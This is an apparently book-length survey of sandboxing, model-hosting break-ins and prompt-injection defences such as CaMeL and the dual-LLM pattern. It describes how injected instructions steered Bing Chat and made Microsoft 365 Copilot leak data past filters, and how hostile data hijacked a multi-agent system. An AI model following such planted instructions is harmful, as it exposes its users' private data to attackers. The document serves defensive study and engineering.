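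This doesn't make gVisor weaker than a container. The tests recorded the code that ordinary work used, not all the code that an attacker could reach. It also matters which lines run. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. A sandbox that restricts attackers to that well-tested code may be safer even if it runs more lines overall.

None of these studies measured how hard it was to break out. Agache and colleagues set numerical targets for memory and speed but admitted that isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative". Their confidence in Firecracker rested on its design, testing and years of use, and they were judging their own company's product. Engineers still combine these mechanisms for AI agents. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's survey, recommends gVisor as one of several nested layers.

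### What shared hardware gives away

Two virtual machines can leak information to each other even if the hypervisor works perfectly, because they share a processor. Ristenpart and colleagues demonstrated this on EC2. They studied how Amazon assigned customers to servers and, for a few dollars, had a 40% chance of placing their own virtual machine on the same server as a chosen target.

The researchers then used the processor's *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A customer can't read a neighbour's data there but can time its own reads, which slow down when the neighbour's activity has pushed the customer's data out. On EC2, the researchers used these timings to confirm that they shared a server with a target and to roughly estimate how much traffic a neighbour's website was getting.

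On a similar machine in their laboratory, the researchers could detect keystrokes on the neighbouring virtual machine, missing only 5% of them. The timing was precise enough for a known method of guessing passwords. They didn't extract an encryption key, which would have needed much finer measurements.

Two cooperating virtual machines on EC2 could also use the cache as one of Lampson's covert channels, sending each other about 0.2 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 21 minutes to send.

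In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on processors that could reveal the contents of memory. They were more serious than the 2009 research, which had mostly revealed when a neighbour was busy. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. It discards the results if the prediction was wrong, but the early work leaves traces in the cache that careful timing can reveal. Meltdown let an ordinary program on affected processors read the kernel's memory, which on a container host could include other customers' data. Spectre manipulated the predictions so that another program's early work exposed that program's secrets, and in some cases it worked from a virtual machine against the host.

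According to Agache and colleagues, no single layer can stop all such attacks, so Amazon combined several measures in Lambda. It turned on the host kernel's protections, stopped virtual machines from sharing identical pages of memory, and turned off the feature that lets one processor core run two threads at once. Some of these measures reduce performance, and Agache and colleagues accept that operators with less at stake may leave them out.

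Ristenpart and colleagues concluded that the only complete defence was not to share a server. They suggested letting customers pay for their own machines, and estimated that with good scheduling the wasted capacity would never have to exceed one physical machine per customer for each type of virtual machine. A laboratory protecting its model weights could easily afford that, but for the small firm in the running example it would probably cost far more than the coding agent itself.

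### Checking every request

Companies had long protected their networks with an outer firewall and allowed relatively free movement inside it. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* (Ward, 2014) explains that an attacker who gets past the firewall can easily reach the company's internal systems. The paper describes BeyondCorp, Google's replacement for this model, and traces the project to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009.

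Google stopped giving its internal network any special trust, so being in the office no longer gets an employee into an application. *BeyondCorp*, by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, describes how access depends instead on who the user is, which device they have and what state the device is in.

The general name for this approach is *zero trust*. NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance on it in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). Every request for a resource goes through a *policy enforcement point*, which can allow or refuse it. According to NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), the decision takes into account the requester's identity and role, the health of the device and the sensitivity of the resource. If the request meets the company's policy, the system opens a secure session and continues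 to assess the risk throughout. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation, applied to a network of machines instead of one computer. SecurityWeek reports that NIST advises companies to adopt zero trust in steps and to run it alongside their older arrangements during the transition.

Permissions also need to expire. The software company Tetrate, summarising the NIST guidance, says that each decision to grant access should last for one session or even one request. Short-lived credentials put this into practice. A stolen password may work for months, but a token that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who finds it in a log the next day. Expiry doesn't help against a thief who uses the token immediately.

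*Segmentation* divides the network into small zones and allows only the connections the work requires, so an attacker who takes over one machine can reach few others. BeyondCorp rejected segmentation as the main protection because being in the right zone does not establish who is making a request. Segmentation is still useful as a second barrier when an identity check fails.

Zero trust mainly protects access to a company's own resources, and an agent that uploads source code to an outside website isn't requesting access to any of them. Stopping the upload requires *egress filtering* at the network gateway. The filter works only if the sandbox has no other route out, so the provider has to enforce it outside the virtual machine, where code running in the machine cannot change the filter.

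Suppose the hosted coding agent installs a library containing hostile code, and the provider runs each session in a microVM. The code may take over the guest kernel, but it would still have to exploit a flaw in Firecracker, KVM or the processor to reach another customer. Segmentation stops it from connecting to other sandboxes or to the weight storage. The hostile code can use the session's GitHub token, but only through the proxy, for one branch and until the token expires. The gateway blocks it from sending the firm's source code to any site not on the allowlist.

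Identity checks provide less protection if hostile code acts through the agent's own session. The code's requests come from the right sandbox with a valid token, so the proxy accepts them even when they contain a harmful commit.

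## Platforms that host other people's models, 2021 to 2026

Loading some model files runs code that the file's author put there, so a platform that hosts other people's models should treat them as untrusted. Cloud providers built strong isolation because they expected customers to run their own code. A model-hosting company can more easily overlook the need for it, because it may think of a model as a file of numbers and distrust only the text that strangers send to it. If it then loads the file among its own software, it puts the model on the trusted side of the boundary. Wiz, a cloud security company that broke into several of these platforms with their owners' cooperation, concluded that models are in practice code.

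### Model files that run code

A program saves a model by writing the objects in its memory to a file, and loads it by rebuilding them from that file. Python, the language most developers use for this work, has a built-in format called *pickle* that can store almost any object. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, adopted it.

A pickle file is a small program that Python runs one instruction at a time to reconstruct an object, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025). Some instructions create a number or a list. Others call a Python function, because some objects need one to rebuild them. The file's author can pick a function that has nothing to do with models, and it runs before the user has a model to inspect. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011 and have found files on Hugging Face that steal credentials when loaded. *An Empirical Study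 of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other formats with the same danger, including HDF5.

Hugging Face released a replacement, *safetensors*, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a short header describing the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function.

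Pickle is still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. The repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, so many users may have loaded the safe version, but some 400 million were from repositories with only pickle. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models had adopted safetensors, though that figure probably covers many less popular models.

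People who still need pickle files can use a scanner, which looks for calls to functions on a blocklist of dangerous ones. PyTorch's restricted loader uses an allowlist, which is the safer default, but Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model the loader would refuse. The maintainers of flair, a language-processing library, turned the loader off in their own code so that their models would work. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability applies here, because a protection that stops ordinary work gives people a reason to remove it.

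Kellas and colleagues tried to make the allowlist easier to live with by deriving a separate one for each library from its source code. In a test, their tool blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. But attackers can still get around file-level checks. In July 2026, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun reported in *ShadowPickle* that malicious files had evaded scanners as well as PyTorch's restricted loader.

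Switching to safetensors removes the code from the weights file but not necessarily from the model. Loading a model also requires a description of how its layers fit together, which may be a Python program supplied with the weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that weights-only formats merely shift the trust problem to this program. Maintainers also tend to keep the old pickle file beside the new one. Some platforms let customers upload containers or training jobs, which are code by design, so no file format can make them safe.

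### Three platforms that Wiz tested

Hugging Face's Inference API let visitors try a model on the company's servers. The company scanned pickle files and labelled the suspicious ones, but it ran them anyway because so many users depended on the format. Wiz uploaded its own model, whose code ran inside a container when the service loaded it.

The boundary that failed was between the container and the machine it ran on. A cloud machine gets its credentials from a *metadata service*, an internal address meant for that machine's own use. Engineers call such credentials *ambient* because a program can use them just by running in the right place. Hugging Face had not blocked containers from reaching the metadata service, so a customer's code could take on the machine's identity and read secrets belonging to the wider cluster. Wiz judged that an attacker could then have reached other customers'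 private models.

Wiz recommended a setting that prevents containers from reaching the metadata service. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and segmented the areas where models run. This was two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems by themselves. Hugging Face considered banning the pickle format but chose to keep supporting it with warnings and scans, which took its engineers considerable work.

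Wiz found a different weakness in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. Applications were well isolated while running, but the platform also executed customers' code while building them. The build environment could write to a registry (a store of finished container images) that other customers' applications also used, so a hostile customer could have overwritten those images. Wiz advised requiring authentication even for internal registries and limiting who can reach them.

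Replicate, another hosting company, ran containers that customers had packaged themselves, so it knew it was running strangers' code. It placed a trusted program called the director beside each model to send instructions to the model and communicate with the rest of the platform. The model and the director were separate processes but shared a network namespace, so a model could eavesdrop on the director's traffic, which was unencrypted and included secret tokens. Replicate described the flaw in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024).

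Much of that traffic went to a central queue that served many customers. An attacker could have read and altered every customer's prompts and results, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*.

Replicate's engineers had known that the traffic needed encryption but had put the work off because they thought network isolation gave them time. The isolation didn't work, because they had missed the shared namespace. On February 2, 2024, less than a day after Wiz advised it, Replicate removed the network privileges that made eavesdropping possible. By February 20 it was encrypting all internal traffic from model containers. nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anybody had exploited the flaw.

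The damage could have spread furthest at SAP, a business software company whose AI Core service trains and runs customers' models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a proxy that kept each customer's job off SAP's internal network. Customers could choose some of their job's settings, and SAP had not blocked one that exempted the job from the proxy's rules. Several services behind the proxy required no authentication. Six shared file stores held customers' code and training data, and a server for installing software gave Wiz administrator control of the whole cluster.

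Customers had also given AI Core the keys to their accounts at Amazon and other providers so it could fetch their data. Wiz could read those keys, so a takeover of SAP's service could have spread to systems SAP didn't run. Wiz reported the flaws on January 25, 2024. SAP released a first fix on February 16, Wiz got around it within two weeks, and SAP had fixed all the flaws by May 15. Google had built BeyondCorp a decade earlier to get rid of this kind of trusted internal network. Wiz thought authentication on the internal services could have reduced the takeover to a minor incident.

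These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Wiz sells cloud security and published accounts of platforms it had broken into. There is little doubt that the flaws were real, since all three companies acknowledged and repaired them. In each case, the customer's code could reach a shared service that held far more than that customer's data, and none of the break-ins required a flaw in the Linux kernel.

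### Servers that anyone can use

Some model servers on the public internet have no password protection. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in authentication, as *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) notes. Anyone who can connect to it can run, copy or delete its models. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer, so this does little harm until an owner changes one setting to allow connections from other computers. Cloud companies now offer one-click installations, which make it easy to set up a server without thinking much about who can reach it.

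SentinelLABS, the research group at the security company SentinelOne, used internet scans by Censys to count Ollama servers reachable from the internet. *Silent Brothers*, the resulting report, lists 175,108 distinct hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. This is a cumulative total, not the number open at any moment. It may count some computers several times, because home internet addresses change and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts kept reappearing and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, so they are a better measure of the lasting problem.

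Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk because it lets models take actions. This may overstate the risk for many of the hosts, since Ollama is an inference server and another program has to carry out any tool call. The scans are stronger evidence that strangers can use the owners' computing power for free, for instance to write spam.

Ray is a framework that spreads computing jobs, including training runs, across many machines. Its job interface is designed to run whatever code the caller submits. For years its developers left out authentication and told operators to keep clusters on a trusted network. An operator who exposes the interface beyond that network gives strangers control of the cluster and access to any credentials and training data on it.

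### Connecting containers to graphics processors

Most AI computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), but a container can't normally use the GPU in its host machine. NVIDIA, the main manufacturer, supplies a Container Toolkit that gives containers this access. The toolkit runs on the host with high privileges while the container is starting, before the container's restrictions are fully in force. It also handles files and settings from the container image, which on a hosting platform may come from a hostile customer.

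Wiz discovered in 2024 that NVIDIA's container toolkit checked the location of certain files and later used them without checking again, even though the container's author could make them change in between. A hostile container could use this flaw to gain control of the host. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against reusing an earlier decision in this way. The Stack's *Critical NVIDIA container bug is an ‘old school’ risk to AI workloads* dates NVIDIA's first fix to September 25, 2024, 26 days after the company learned of the flaw. That fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA closed the gap in a later version. The flaw also affected gVisor, because the toolkit ran on the host, outside gVisor's second kernel.

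*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz tried the flaw on two live platforms. On Replicate, the researchers escaped to the host and found the password for the same central queue. Replicate had added encryption to protect network traffic, but the host still needed the password to operate, so the researchers could again reach customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, the host held credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, and these gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models. Both companies worked with Wiz on repairs.

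Wiz reported another escape through the toolkit in May 2025. A privileged set-up program on the host accepted settings from the container image, so whoever built the image could influence what the program did. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity as 9.0 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2025-23266*. NVIDIA published its security bulletin in July. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* warns that on shared machines a hostile customer could have taken every other customer's data and models, and advises platforms to have at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, in addition to the container.

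That advice is harder to follow for code that runs on GPUs. Firecracker's designers left out GPU support, so a platform needs a larger virtual machine monitor that can give a guest direct access to the GPU.

### Sharing and encrypting GPU memory

Wiz's researchers originally wondered whether a shared GPU could itself expose other customers' models or prompts. According to Wiz, they set that question aside once they saw how many openings the helper software offered, so their results provide little evidence about the GPU itself.

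The risk depends on how a platform allocates GPUs among customers. Programs can take turns on a whole chip while its driver keeps their memory separate. This is cheap, but every customer depends on the driver. The platform also has to erase memory between customers. On some data-centre GPUs, the operator can divide the chip into partitions, each with its own memory and processing units. Giving each customer a whole GPU separates them most clearly, but it leaves expensive hardware idle whenever a customer has no work.

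All these arrangements protect customers from each other, but they leave the platform's own administrators able to read everything. *Confidential computing* is meant to exclude the administrators too. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read, and recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to work on the GPU. The customer also needs evidence that the right software is running on a genuine chip, which *remote attestation* provides:

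1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
4. If both are right, the customer sends the data, or the key that decrypts the model weights.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses Apple's own servers to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and Apple designed the servers to keep no user data after replying. Apple also chooses the models that run there. Security is harder for a platform that hosts other people's models. Attestation, the check that identifies a server's software, doesn't show that the software is harmless, so a hostile model running in encrypted memory can still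 misuse whatever the customer gives it.

Much of the cost comes from encrypting data on its way to the GPU. Suppose encryption cuts the speed of that connection from 50 gigabytes a second to 4. Loading a model with 140 gigabytes of weights would then take

$$\frac{140}{4} = 35 \text{ seconds instead of } \frac{140}{50} = 2.8 \text{ seconds.}$$

A two-megabyte request would take only half a millisecond, which nobody would notice in an answer that takes several seconds. On these assumptions, the overhead would hardly affect a company serving one popular model, but it would recur constantly on a hosting platform that keeps swapping thousands of rarely used models in and out.

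In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD processors. The attacker opens the server and places a device between the processor and its memory. With TEE.fail, researchers extracted keys used for attestation, so an attacker could present an unprotected machine as a protected one. Confidential computing is still useful against a remote intruder or an administrator without physical access, but a customer who distrusts the people in the data centre can't rely on it alone.

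### A design for hostile models

The failures suggest designing the platform as if any uploaded model could be used to attack it. The table gives each stage its own environment and lists the cases in which this separation would have limited the damage.

| Stage | Where it runs | What it can reach | Relevant failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and converting an unknown file | A microVM that the platform deletes afterwards | No network and no credentials; one file in, one file out | Hugging Face's Inference API |
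| Building a customer's application | A separate build network | Approved package sources and that customer's part of the registry | Hugging Face Spaces |
| Serving a model with custom code | A virtual machine for one customer, with a GPU or hardware partition | That customer's queue, through a short-lived token | Replicate; the NVIDIA flaws |
| Managing the platform | A control network that runs no customer code | The other networks, with authentication on every service | SAP AI Core; DigitalOcean |

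The conversion stage turns pickle files into safetensors. Hostile code may well run there, but the stage has no credentials to steal and no way to send data out. The code could tamper with the converted file, so the serving machine has to treat that file as untrusted too. The risk there is much smaller, because reading a safetensors file involves only a header and some numbers. Conversion doesn't need a GPU, so it can run in Firecracker.

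Conversion also saves money later. If a model uses safetensors and a standard architecture, only the platform's own code runs, so customers can share serving machines with less risk. The platform then needs separate virtual machines only for models that bring their own code. Hugging Face's reluctance to ban pickle suggests that there will be many such models for some time.

Removing ambient credentials matters most when isolation fails. Suppose a cluster has 700 machines with ten customers on each. An escape from a container exposes ten customers if the machine's credentials cover only its own work, and 7,000 if they cover the whole cluster. If each customer had a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escaped a container would need another flaw to reach the other nine customers on that machine.

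Customers still have to decide which models to trust with their data. A closed network stops a hostile model from sending users' prompts to its author, but the model can still return wrong answers.

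## Agents that read untrusted text, 2022 to 2026

A platform can contain a hostile model file in a virtual machine, but an agent with a sound model may still follow an attacker's instructions after reading them on a web page. This attack is called *prompt injection*. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term, as he recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command.

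### Why a model follows the text it reads

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and data as a single sequence of *tokens* (short pieces of text) and computes each new token from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to follow the text after some markers than after others. A sentence in a file can therefore have the same effect as a sentence from the user.

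*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could steer a model remotely by planting instructions in text the model would later retrieve. Researchers had at first assumed that the attacker would be the person typing, so the paper called this *indirect* prompt injection. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, could read the web page a user had open, and hidden text on that page was enough to steer it. Greshake and colleagues compared reading retrieved text to running a stranger's program. They expected that an attacker could often state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps. They also thought an email assistant might spread malicious text to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

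In 2025, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Copilot is a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw, called EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June (Willison, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Instructions in the email made Copilot look up private data and put it into a web address, so a request to that address carried the data to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions and a filter meant to remove links. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025)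 reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

Copilot was a confused deputy because the attacker got it to leak data it had permission to read. The company's documents and an outsider's email were in the same model input with no boundary between them, so the defence depended on recognising the attack.

### How often injections succeed

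Developers can train models to resist instructions in retrieved text, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic's Gray Swan benchmark figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5 to 6% for 100 adaptive ones. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 100$, this gives 9.5%, which is higher than the measured figure. The rounded 0.1% may be slightly too high, or some of the benchmark's targets may have resisted the attacker no matter how many times they tried.

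Even a 0.1% success rate is a problem for a large service. If a company runs a million coding sessions a day and one in a thousand encounters planted text, attackers get 1,000 single attempts a day, and about one should succeed. If they could instead make 100 adaptive attempts against each of 1,000 customers, they would succeed against 50 or 60 of them. Attackers can do much of this adapting in advance by buying an account and testing their text on the same model.

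The average can also mislead because successes are concentrated in certain attacks. In Anthropic's internal phishing exercise, the same prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs. If malicious text in a popular library's documentation worked that reliably, it would take over nearly every session that read it. Willison is similarly sceptical of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep looking for the other 5%.

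In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues published newer figures from an adapted version of the AgentDojo benchmark. In AgentDojo, an agent does everyday tasks, such as answering emails or making payments, while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. In the adapted version, a central agent hands parts of the work to specialised agents. They tested each model on 949 combinations of a task and an attack.

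| Model | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is a good result, though its true rate on these attacks could be as high as 0.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale testing. Flash Lite's low rate probably has little to do with its training, since it completes only 28% of its user's tasks and will also fail at most of an attacker's.

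Attack success rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model hardened against prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Even if some injections will always succeed, designers can limit what a hijacked agent can do. Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. He lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Slack. The vendors usually fixed the flaw by removing the agent's way to send information out.

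That doesn't help users who connect tools from different sources, because they can recreate the combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to publish that data. One GitHub connector had all three by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can write, and private repositories, and it could publish the results in a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

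- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

"Change state" widens Willison's condition to cover an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them. But the rule still permits A and C together, and a hijacked agent with no private data can do harm if it can change something important. Meta's example of this pair is a research assistant whose browser runs in a restrictive sandbox without any saved logins, so there is little to damage. A designer who used the same pair elsewhere would have to check that the agent could do as little damage there.

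The hosted coding agent meets all three conditions. It reads private source code, installs third-party libraries, and can send data out in two narrow ways, by uploading to any allowlisted site that accepts uploads or by pushing to its one branch on GitHub. Outsiders can't normally read a branch of a private repository, so the push hardly counts as a way out on Willison's test, but it counts under Meta's rule because it changes state. The firm therefore needs a person to approve the result, which happens when somebody merges the branch.

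The firm could also remove one of the properties. Meta suggests that an internal coding agent read only material from trusted authors, which might work for a repair that needs no new libraries. Meta also allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties during a session. The coding service could install the libraries in a sandbox that has the list of dependencies but no source code, then cut off the internet before copying the source code in. Hostile text in a library could still steer the agent, but the agent would have no internet connection by the time it saw the private code. This would fail if the agent turned out to need another library partway through the repair.

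Reviewing a coding agent's branch before merging it is still hard. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a hijacked agent doesn't have to send data out in a web request itself. It can write the request into the program, which will send the data when the firm runs it. A tired reviewer could easily miss the added request.

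### Six patterns and the two-model design

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on today's language models. They recommend building agents for specific tasks, on the principle that untrusted input an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

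| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, since the model doesn't read them |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Misreport its own document |
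| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text without tools | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

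All six design patterns make the agent less flexible. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, the main model sees only a formal description of the functions in outside libraries. A quarantined model writes this description under strict rules, such as a 30-character limit on each name. An injected instruction is unlikely to get through these restrictions, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers often rely on.

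Willison (2023) proposed a two-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads outside text. A *quarantined* model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables. The privileged model can instruct the software to display or send a variable, but it never reads its contents.

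This design still lets hostile text change the data that a plan uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

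### CaMeL: labels on every value

Debenedetti and colleagues set out to close this gap with CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that they described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL keeps the two models and also tracks where every value came from. For Bob's document, it would run a program something like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
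address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

1. The *planner*, which is the privileged model, sees the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes the program in a restricted form of Python without seeing the notes.
2. The *interpreter*, a piece of ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and labels them. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it.
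3. The interpreter passes the notes to the *quarantined reader*, which must answer in a fixed format, such as an email address. If hostile text in the notes fools the reader, it returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the notes, so the program can't turn untrusted data into trusted data by processing it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter calls a *policy*, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The address came from an untrusted source and doesn't belong to anyone allowed to read the document. The policy refuses the call, or the system asks the user.

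CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are labels on data, unlike Hardy's, which are access tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

### Security against completed tasks

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in these tests, but it completes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, or 30%. Without protection, the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed 23% to 89% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaging 71%. These results come from separate experiments, so the gap may not be due to CaMeL alone.

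In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands compared CaMeL with its policies on and off, using only AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks with its policies on. Turning them off about doubled that figure but let some injections succeed. Their own system, Randori, matched the higher score and stopped all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both tests come from researchers presenting a competing system, who had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best result.

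Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, tested the same models with and without CaMeL, leaving its policies off. On their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL. They measured the loss of completed tasks most clearly on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, where the completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Models that plan better seem to lose less, though customers would still be unhappy with a 13-point loss.

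Most of the failures happened because the planner has to decide everything before it sees any data. This is a poor fit for the hosted coding agent, which has to run a test and read the error message before it can choose what to try next. Under CaMeL, its planner would need to write a branch for every likely cause of the error.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a whole computer, where plans have to allow for this kind of uncertainty. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Hostile data can't add a step to a plan, but it can influence which of the existing branches the plan takes, so more branches give an attacker more opportunities to steer the agent.

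### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL doesn't make the content of an answer trustworthy. Hostile text in the meeting notes could still produce a false summary, which the assistant would send to the right person. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. If a user pasted in an attacker's prompt, as the employee in Anthropic's exercise did, it would go directly to the planner, and only a policy could then stop the upload.

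Someone has to write and maintain those policies. Willison worries about this because he finds ordinary cloud permissions hard enough, and because users who get too many approval requests start approving everything. Nikolaou and colleagues add that each policy examines one tool call at a time, so it can't naturally express a rule about the whole run, such as requiring the agent to resolve a security incident before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the planner's program against such rules before any tool runs.

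The interpreter can also fail to mark data as untrusted. Garby and colleagues found that a value could keep its trusted label even when untrusted data had helped determine it. They also found that when a program fails and the planner retries, the new attempt starts with clean labels, although error messages from the last attempt may contain untrusted information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove where information goes, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

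Another problem arises when agents delegate work to other agents. Anthropic warns that a system may trust a sub-agent's report more than raw tool output because the report came from one of its own components. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies off, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and included the summary in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so hostile text from the database reached its planner, which added a step to email an outsider.

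The fix splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction must not depend on anything a tool returned, and the receiving planner can't read the data. With this change, no attack succeeded in the paper's version of AgentDojo. Completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

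## Protecting model weights and the first written requirements, 2023 to 2026

When AI companies first put security promises in writing, they were more worried about model theft than about prompt injection, which mostly threatens the people who use an agent. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights.

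Model weights are tempting to steal because they are expensive to train but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent. A thief can also run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. One of Meta's language models had already leaked online in 2023.

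Weights are also easier to guard than most of a laboratory's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and one of them could leak it from memory. A frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more, and few people need to read them directly.

### Five attackers and five levels

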